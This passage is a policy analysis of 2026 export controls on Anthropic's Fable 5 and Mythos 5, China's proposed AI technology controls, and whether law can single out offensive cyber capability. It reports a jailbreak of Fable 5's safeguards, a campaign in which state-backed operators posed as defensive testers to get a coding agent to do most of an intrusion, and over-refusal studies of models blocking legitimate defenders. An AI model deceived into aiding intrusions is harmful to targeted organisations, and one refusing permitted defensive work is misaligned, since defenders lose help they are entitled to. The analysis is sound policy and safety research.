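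Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others with access to the Amazon report could check the result. The government published no comparable evidence. It still had some reason for concern, because a technique that first produces something trivial may produce more once people refine it. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

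Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". A *Wall Street Journal* report had suggested that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the safeguards alone are unlikely to explain the letter.

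Some observers suspected a political motive behind the order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused contract terms allowing the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. This makes the suspicion of a political motive harder to dismiss but does not prove it, since Commerce had a specific report about Fable 5.

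### How the restriction ended

The Commerce Department first relaxed the restriction on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "certain trusted partners" could have it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* published extracts from the letter. The letter removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Anthropic described the named organisations as American. The law firm Mayer Brown noted that Fable 5 remained restricted.

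Releasing the less protected version first makes sense if the government cared mainly about who would use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks". These are much easier to assess for known organisations than for the public. Lutnick kept the right to revise the scope of the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

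On 30 June he wrote again to say that neither model still needed an export licence, including for deemed exports. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

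By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to report significant jailbreaks promptly and to set aside computing power for government tests. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5.

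Commerce published no criteria for lifting the restriction, so it is hard to tell which of these steps mattered. Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked for such criteria in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested all of them against the same standard.

Anthropic has since argued that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it is drafting a proposed scale for judging them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it let the user do more than existing tools allow, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into an attack and was easy to find out about. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would presumably score low on the first criterion if other models could do the same things,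 although the government might not accept that criterion.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed the restriction on Mythos. OpenAI had planned to make them generally available. Instead, it gave a limited preview to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

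OpenAI said that it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It also said that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

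GPT-5.6 was not subject to a licence requirement. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen its main competitor lose two products in one evening after refusing a similar request. Kessler made the connection fairly plain in July, when a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

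The voluntary framework was due by 1 August, and an official said the administration had finalised it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House to publish it. By then large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview, according to Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had still not released the framework that month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

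The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing", and its main claim is reasonable. The order has no penalty for refusing a review, but Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a particular model the same day, as Kessler told Congress. There is also no public rule setting out what the government will ask of developers. The think tank opposes the administration on most things, and some of its fears are speculative, such as the government favouring one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election.

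### Whether Commerce had the legal authority

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. These letters take effect without public comment. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce had never used one to restrict every foreign national in the world.

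The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

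Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for the second ground, but knew of no precedent for applying it to all foreigners. Commerce could reply that a narrower ban would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can sign up as a customer from any country. But the officer could also pose as an American, and the letter left Americans free to use both models.

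#### Is using a model an export?

Most of the legal argument is about hosted access, where only text crosses the border and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that House members thought BIS did not already have this power.

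Commerce also had difficulty with users inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone to technology is not a release.

The government might answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a massive number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. An engineer can sometimes do this, with difficulty, but giving object code to a foreign national in the United States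 is not a deemed export. The essay argues that ordinary use of a model should not count as one just because distillation is possible.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority "plausible". But his analysis shows that the answer depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling:

- The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.
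- The model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks.
- A ban on all access would need a preventive justification, namely that the safeguards are too weak to stop dangerous answers from getting out.

The argument about answers is the closest to the 2015 dispute, in which BIS wanted to control unpublished explanations of how to develop intrusion software. A model can write such an explanation on request. But Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than particular answers, some of which, such as recipes or poems, would not meet Rozenshtein's test. The letter also did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop or use.

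Commerce would also have had to deal with the exemption for published software. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic, because American export rules do not apply to software that is already widely disseminated. Anthropic never published Fable 5 itself, which seems to weaken the defence. But if giving someone access releases the model, Anthropic had already released it to a very large part of the public, and Commerce would have had to explain why that did not count as publication.

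#### Procedure and the lawsuit

The members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler told the House committee there had been no interagency review and the law did not require one for an is-informed letter. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, so other agencies may scrutinise a decision about a single shipment more than one that removed a product worldwide.

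Anthropic objected to the letter but did not challenge it in court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the case did not settle whether the government had the authority to issue it.

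The legal case against treating ordinary use as an export seems stronger than the case for it, at least under BIS's interpretation of the rules until June. That did not help Anthropic's customers, because a company facing criminal penalties and a 90-minute deadline will usually comply before challenging the order, and the government can withdraw the order before a judge rules.

### China's Announcement No. 48

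On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed additions to their catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with permission. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) covers 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, so hacking is only part of what the ministries want to control.

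A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce explained the proposal the same day in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). China would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery by requiring a licence. In 2015 BIS had insisted that it wanted to control only certain tools and know-how for exploiting vulnerabilities, not the search for them, whereas China would control AI technology for the search itself.

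The spokesperson used two versions of the ban's wording. One refers to malicious code generation "driven" by AI, and the other to generation driven autonomously by AI. The second version might leave out a tool that a person directs step by step. The stated purpose is to keep such technology from non-state groups and other malicious actors who could attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems.

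Technical thresholds go in an annex to the announcement, and the ministries invited comments on them. According to the spokesperson, most of the 40 technologies have specific technical indicators. One solar entry, for example, covers polysilicon production lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The names of the two hacking entries contain no such figure and describe only what the technology does. The ministries also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced.

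#### What counts as an export

China's proposal treats hosted access almost the opposite way from Lutnick's letter. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. Selling access to a restricted model through an API (a connection that lets other programs use it), an app, a website or a subscription service would not count as exporting the model, and neither would running a lightweight version on a user's own device. But installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count.

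If a German bank wanted to use a Chinese company's restricted model, it could send requests to the company's servers in China without the company needing an export licence. The company would need a licence to install the model on the bank's servers in Frankfurt. If it used its own cloud servers in Frankfurt instead, it might qualify for an automatic licence, because the ministry considers that arrangement easier to control. Under the letter to Anthropic, access through servers in the company's home country would also have needed a licence.

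AI technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, would fall outside the controls. The spokesperson treated open-sourcing restricted technology for the first time as a form of export, but one that would qualify for an automatic licence, approved practically on filing. Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. Presumably they would not cover technology on the prohibited list, which exporters cannot get a licence to send abroad.

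#### What already applies

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. They said they had consulted research institutions, industry bodies and major companies before publishing the list. A registration requirement took effect on 16 October, before the comment period closed, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must register before exporting any listed technology, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. They must identify the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

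This interim rule applies when an exporter transfers ownership of technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The rule does not list telling a foreign colleague inside China about a technology, so it has no explicit counterpart to the American deemed export. As in the United States in 2015, exporters would have to decide for themselves whether their technology fits the description.

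### The measures beside the 2015 proposal

| Measure | Object controlled | Trigger | Exemptions | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, May 2015 | Tools for making, delivering or running intrusion software, and know-how for developing it | Export anywhere except Canada, or release of technology to a foreign national | Published software and information, and some exports for the US government | Public proposal with two months for comments, later withdrawn |
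| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Developer chooses to submit a model | Participation is voluntary | Government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, under an unpublished framework |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Any access by a foreign national, anywhere | None at first, then named partners and foreign staff for Mythos 5 | Private letter with immediate effect, lifted on 30 June |
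| China's Announcement No. 48, October 2026 | Listed AI technologies, including malicious code generation (prohibited) and vulnerability discovery (restricted) | Transfer of the technology from China to another country | Technology already public; API, app and online service access is outside the scope | Public proposal with one month for comments, and compulsory registration in the meantime |

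## Can a rule single out offensive capability in a general-purpose model?

The 2013 entries required exporters to decide whether a tool was "specially designed or modified" to work with intrusion software. This was hard even for debuggers and malware sandboxes, which have a narrow purpose. Anthropic sells Fable 5 for programming, research and office work, and the model gained its ability to write exploits along with its other abilities. A rule based on what the model was designed for will therefore tend to miss it, while a rule based on what it can do will also cover all of its lawful uses.

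### What developers trained their models to do

Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. This is plausible because a programmer fixing a memory error and an attacker exploiting it both have to work out how bad input reaches the faulty line and what it overwrites there. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports a similar result in biology. The company's newest models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them to do so.

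If Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos Preview is right, the 2013 wording would not cover the model. Outsiders cannot check that account because the training data is private. Entry 4.D.4 covers software specially designed or modified to generate intrusion software, and Anderson read that phrase as requiring properties "peculiarly responsible" for meeting the description. The properties that let a general model write an exploit also let it fix a payroll program, so they are not peculiar to intrusion software.

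GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a harder case because accounts of its training differ. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that Z.ai had not trained it as a dedicated cybersecurity model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. The card also says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from later training.

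All three accounts could be true if security exercises were one part of a broad training programme. But a design test would depend on how the developer described that programme. Practice at hacking might count as modifying the model, while "scaling up general training" would not. A developer could therefore choose the second description to avoid needing a licence. Even on Axios's account, the model might fall outside the 2013 entry, because finding a vulnerability is not the same as generating intrusion software.

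*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that AI has no distinct software or hardware components that a government could restrict without impeding ordinary computing. It proposes that export controls focus instead on training data, which it considers the distinguishing feature of an AI system. An official could check whether a training set contained exploit-writing exercises more reliably than they could judge what the developer intended. But a rule based on such exercises would still miss Mythos Preview if its skills came from ordinary code.

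The entry on malicious code generation that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed would clearly cover a purpose-built malware generator, but the name leaves unclear whether it would also cover a general-purpose model that can write malware on request.

### Three tests applied to five products

Suppose a government wants to keep strong hacking tools away from spies and criminals, and to leave defenders and everyone else alone. It could base its rule on any of these tests:

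- **Design:** the developer made or modified the product to break into systems.
- **Capability:** the product scores above a set level on a test of writing exploits.
- **Authorised use:** the rule restricts a product only when someone uses it on a system without the owner's permission.

| Product | Design test | Capability test | Authorised-use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware console | Caught, correctly | Missed, because the console manages infected phones and writes no exploits | Caught, if the seller finds out what the customer is doing |
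| Penetration-testing framework | Caught, wrongly for most buyers | Not caught, because people write the exploits it runs | Free for permitted testing, but an attacker can fake permission |
| Automated bug-finder | Free if it only reports flaws, caught if it writes exploits to prove them | Probably free, unless the test also rewards finding flaws | Free on a company's own code, but caught when researchers probe an online service unasked in order to report its flaws |
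| General model with safeguards | Missed, including anything that a jailbreak releases | Caught with all its lawful uses, if officials test it without the safeguards | Free for recipes and permitted testing, but the developer sees only what users claim |
| Agent tuned for exploits | Caught, even when defenders use it | Caught if it is good enough, even when defenders use it | Free for permitted testing, but nobody can check once users have downloaded the weights |

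The capability test would miss the product that led Britain to ask for controls, because a console such as FinSpy Agent would score zero on an exploit benchmark. A capability rule for AI therefore could not replace the intrusion software entries and would have to supplement them.

The design test also produces an odd result in the last two rows. The rule would cover a small model that a student tuned for exploits, even if it turned out fairly weak, but it would not cover Mythos 5.

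In principle, the authorised-use test produces the fewest mistakes. It also resembles what licensing officers already do when they consider who is buying and why, but these facts can be hard to find out. A spyware vendor works closely with its customers and can learn who they are, while a company that hosts an AI model may see only a few lines of text from a stranger.

Attackers have already exploited the overlap between offensive and defensive security work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators passed the attacks off to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly 30 organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

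### Can developers remove the skill?

A capability test would do far less damage if developers could remove a model's exploit skill without weakening its programming ability. Removing certain training data might make a model worse at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that models did much worse in phases of an attack where they had little training data, such as reverse engineering.

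#### Filtering the training data

The best results so far come from outside cybersecurity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering dangerous knowledge about biological and other weapons out of the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with further training, for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (word fragments), and the suppression held up. Similar earlier work used models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps.

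*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies which found that undoing pretraining data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing a fix applied after training. In one, Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. This is encouraging because frontier models are far larger.

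It is less clear that filtering would work for exploits. A developer can drop papers on dangerous viruses without making a model worse at programming, but knowledge of exploits is mixed with knowledge of memory layout, operating systems and debugging, often on the same page. A bug report may explain how an overflow lets an attacker take control and then give the corrected code. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so filtering by document can remove good data too, and it filters individual tokens instead. Token filtering might keep the rest of the bug report, but it would not help if the model can work out the attack from the correction.

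According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company curated the training data for Beam, an open-weight coding model with 501 billion parameters, to exclude offensive cyber content. Even so, when the company tested Beam on 50 capture-the-flag tasks (exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems), it judged the model's ability "competent but clearly bounded". The filtering may have made Beam weaker at hacking, but nobody can say by how much without an unfiltered version to compare it with.

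#### Unlearning

According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Researchers have nonetheless reported impressive numbers for "unlearning", which means suppressing specific knowledge in a finished model.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested a method that redirects a model's internal activity away from a chosen topic while the model runs. On WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, the method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

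There are several reasons to doubt that this apparently clean separation would carry over to exploits. Choosing the right answer from four options is very different from spending hours turning a crash into a working attack. Most of MMLU is not about programming, so it would reveal little of any damage to programming ability, which is most at risk. And the method leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who had downloaded the model could run it without the redirection.

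The test also mixes harmless knowledge with dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a human review of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions, in which 20 tested nothing dangerous, such as one about the command that changes a file's permissions. If that share holds for the whole test, a method that removed only dangerous knowledge would leave Zephyr-7B with a score of about 28%, because the model would keep its original accuracy on the harmless questions. The reported 26.47% is slightly lower, so the method may have removed some ordinary knowledge too, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

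#### Opus 4.7

The most relevant trial was on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026 and which was less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities (quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarised the model's cyber ability as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reported large gains in other areas, including a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents.

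So general ability rose while hacking ability stayed roughly the same. This is the best available evidence that a developer can hold one back while improving the other, but it is weak, because the comparison is between two successive models and we don't know what Opus 4.7 would have scored without the intervention. Keeping a skill level steady for one release is also easier than removing the skill from a model as strong as Mythos 5. In addition to using this method, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that block high-risk requests.

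### Can developers block the requests instead?

Anthropic left the hacking skill in the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, and added a safeguard to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI classifier. If the probe and classifier together indicate that the conversation should not continue, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually takes over.

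Anthropic tested the safeguards on ExploitBench, a benchmark built from 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On average this happened after 27 turns, when the model had already done some work, but Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 offers attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8. That conclusion applies to users who do not try to get around the safeguards. The Amazon researchers tried to get around them in June, with some success.

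The barrier, however, separates offensive from ordinary use only crudely. Anthropic designed it to block dual-use work as well. At launch the company reported that safeguards of all kinds, including those for biology, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most users never ask about security, so this average doesn't show how often the safeguards trigger for those who do. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, found that asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

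Developers can narrow such barriers with practice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Many of the diverted requests had been questions about symptoms or laboratory results, which are easy to tell apart from weapons research. A defender's question about malware is much harder to tell apart from an attacker's.

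#### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models refused defensive security requests. It used 2,390 exchanges from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, from 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Refusals reached 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

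Telling the models that the work was permitted made refusals more likely. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned it mainly when asking for something risky, which would explain part of the difference. But when the researchers rewrote the refused requests without the claim, the refusal rate for the tasks that had mentioned authorisation fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

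The models all date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague or generic help as refusal, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. The underlying problem remains. Anyone can type a claim of authorisation, so a model will help liars if it believes such claims and obstruct defenders if it ignores them.

#### Judging the request by its content

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a model should ignore the user's stated purpose and look only at the work requested. They gave three frontier models a request to search cloud storage for passwords, download them and delete the logs. All three refused when the request began with one preamble and complied when it began with another, although the requested actions were identical.

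Their alternative rates a request on its contribution to an attack, the harm the attack could do, its technical difficulty, its value to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. They illustrate the first of these ratings with a private codebase:

1. Asking a model to check the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack.
2. Asking it to look for common security flaws contributes a little.
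3. Asking it to write exploits for those flaws contributes most of the technical work.
4. Asking it to find vulnerable targets online and run the exploits against them completes the attack.

This is a more sensible way to set a refusal policy than banning words such as "exploit", but it also shows why a regulator cannot write down a sharp line. In step 2, a programmer checking their own code and a thief checking stolen code would send the same message. In step 3, a penetration tester needs the exploit as much as a criminal does. Linder and colleagues concede that an attacker can also divide a job into small requests that each look harmless, and that developers would need to monitor requests as a series to detect this.

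### A benchmark score as a legal threshold

If developers cannot reliably isolate offensive skill in a model, a government could still measure that skill to decide which models deserve attention. Export lists already do this for computers, whose performance an exporter can calculate with a formula. No such formula exists for hacking ability, so officials would have to choose a test.

The choice matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it, and concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. Anthropic's scores for three of its models, all without safeguards, show how much the distinction affects the result:

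| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: find a flaw that at least crashes a program | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards full control completed | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Firefox 147: write a full working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

An 80% threshold on CyberGym would put both Mythos models above the line and Opus 4.8 below it, but only by a few points. GLM-5.3 would also be above it, ahead of Mythos 5, although it is far behind on exploit development. On the Firefox test, the same models would score above any threshold between 10% and 70%. Exploit development is also closer to the harm. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability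 to combine partial exploits into complete attacks. A regulator who wanted a threshold should start with exploit development.

Even a good test can mislead, because its results depend on how it is run. Anthropic ran the Firefox test without the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so 88.4% is not the chance of breaking into someone's computer. The time allowed can also change the result. Z.ai's model card reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 36 tasks on a benchmark called ExploitGym with a two-hour limit and 70 with a six-hour limit. If the legal threshold were 50 tasks, the official who set the time limit would decide whether Kimi K3 needed a licence. Some other conditions seem to matter less. When Anthropic prompted Mythos 5 to keep going after it stopped early on ExploitBench, its average rose only from 10.44 to 10.75 of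 the 16 possible steps.

A model that does well on one test may not do well on another. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview took over a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 never took over the system, although it beat Mythos Preview on every test in the table. Small benchmarks also produce uncertain scores. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the British and American governments' estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability had a wide confidence interval because it came from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

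#### Where to set the bar

Measurement cannot determine how much capability is too much. Anthropic's risk framework has two levels for cyber offence. At the lower level, a model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still needs people to complete large operations. At the upper level, it can develop new attacks and carry out whole operations by itself. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower level, but Commerce restricted the model three days after the company published that assessment.

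The executive order leaves the threshold to a classified process. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold. But a company cannot tell whether its model is above a secret threshold, so a number loses its main advantage over a phrase like "specially designed".

Computing power is easier to measure and publish. An American order issued before 2024 required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that equally capable models can need far less computing power. GLM-5.3 supports their point, since its exploit scores were more than double those of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. A threshold on the computing power used for the base model would have treated the two alike.

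American law also has no list entry that officials could attach a score to. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that a Biden administration rule would have created one for model weights, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025. This is one reason Lutnick's letter named two products and gave no capability level.

### Is overbreadth worse for AI, or easier to fix?

There is a good case that a control on a general-purpose model is worse than the 2015 proposal, because it affects everything anyone does with the model. The 2015 proposal would have interfered with particular tools and conversations, but a security company could have carried on with much of its work. According to Anthropic's launch figures, its deliberately cautious safeguards diverted something in fewer than 5% of sessions. The letter of 12 June restricted all sessions. If skill at writing exploits comes from skill at programming, every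 sufficiently good programming model will eventually exceed the threshold for control.

This argument is right about controls on a whole model, but a government can control less than that. Commerce could have required a licence for Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, and left Fable 5 alone. That would have restricted the same skill while sparing nearly all the lawful uses. But officials would have had to trust the safeguards, which they were unwilling to do after the Amazon report. The overbreadth in June therefore came more from what Commerce chose to control than from the technology.

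The opposing argument is that AI is easier to regulate than intrusion software because officials can measure the capability that worries them. In 2015 thousands of researchers would have had to interpret "specially designed", often without a lawyer. A capability threshold would apply to a handful of developers who already test their models for such capabilities. It could also be selective. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it achieved full control on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20. A threshold set between those results would have exempted almost every model in the world.

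A high capability threshold would cover few models at first, but more would pass it over time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that cyber capabilities double every four months, and an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. A threshold also wouldn't distinguish harmful uses of a capable model from legitimate ones. Researchers wouldn't have to guess what the rule covered, as they did in 2015, but their access would still depend on what the government did with the models above the threshold.

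The two arguments are compatible. A government could use exploit-development tests to decide which models to regulate, test each of those with and without its safeguards, and require a licence only for access to the unprotected version. For hosted models, this seems considerably better than either the 2015 proposal or the June letter, provided the safeguards keep working.

Exempting protected versions does not work for open-weight models, which may have no protected version. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6 and that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. CAISI finished that assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights.

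## What do defenders lose when the tools they share with attackers are restricted?

Security professionals objected to both the 2015 proposal and the June 2026 letter on the grounds that attackers do not apply for export licences, so a restriction mostly slows down defenders. This is plausible, but most of the evidence in both years was prediction, because BIS never put its 2015 rule into force and Commerce lifted the restriction on Anthropic's models after 18 days.

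### What companies predicted in 2015

Makers of penetration-testing tools had the clearest case. Immunity, which makes CANVAS, did about 30 per cent of its business abroad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry warns proposed arms export rule will thwart basic cyberdefenses*. Under the proposal, it would have needed licences to sell anywhere abroad except Canada. Its chief executive, Dave Aitel, knew of only two reports in over a decade of anyone using its products for attacks. The true number of attacks is probably higher, since a successful attacker has no reason to tell the vendor.

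Companies with staff in several countries expected the rule to restrict ordinary conversation. Mark Kuhr, co-founder of the security company Synack, told eWeek that the rule would make its business untenable because it worked with researchers in 35 countries. Symantec feared that its American researchers would need a licence for "more than a cursory conversation about new security vulnerabilities" with colleagues abroad. Symantec overstated the problem, because BIS had said that describing a flaw and its cause needed no licence. But explaining how to exploit the flaw reliably would have needed one, and Synack's researchers presumably do that routinely.

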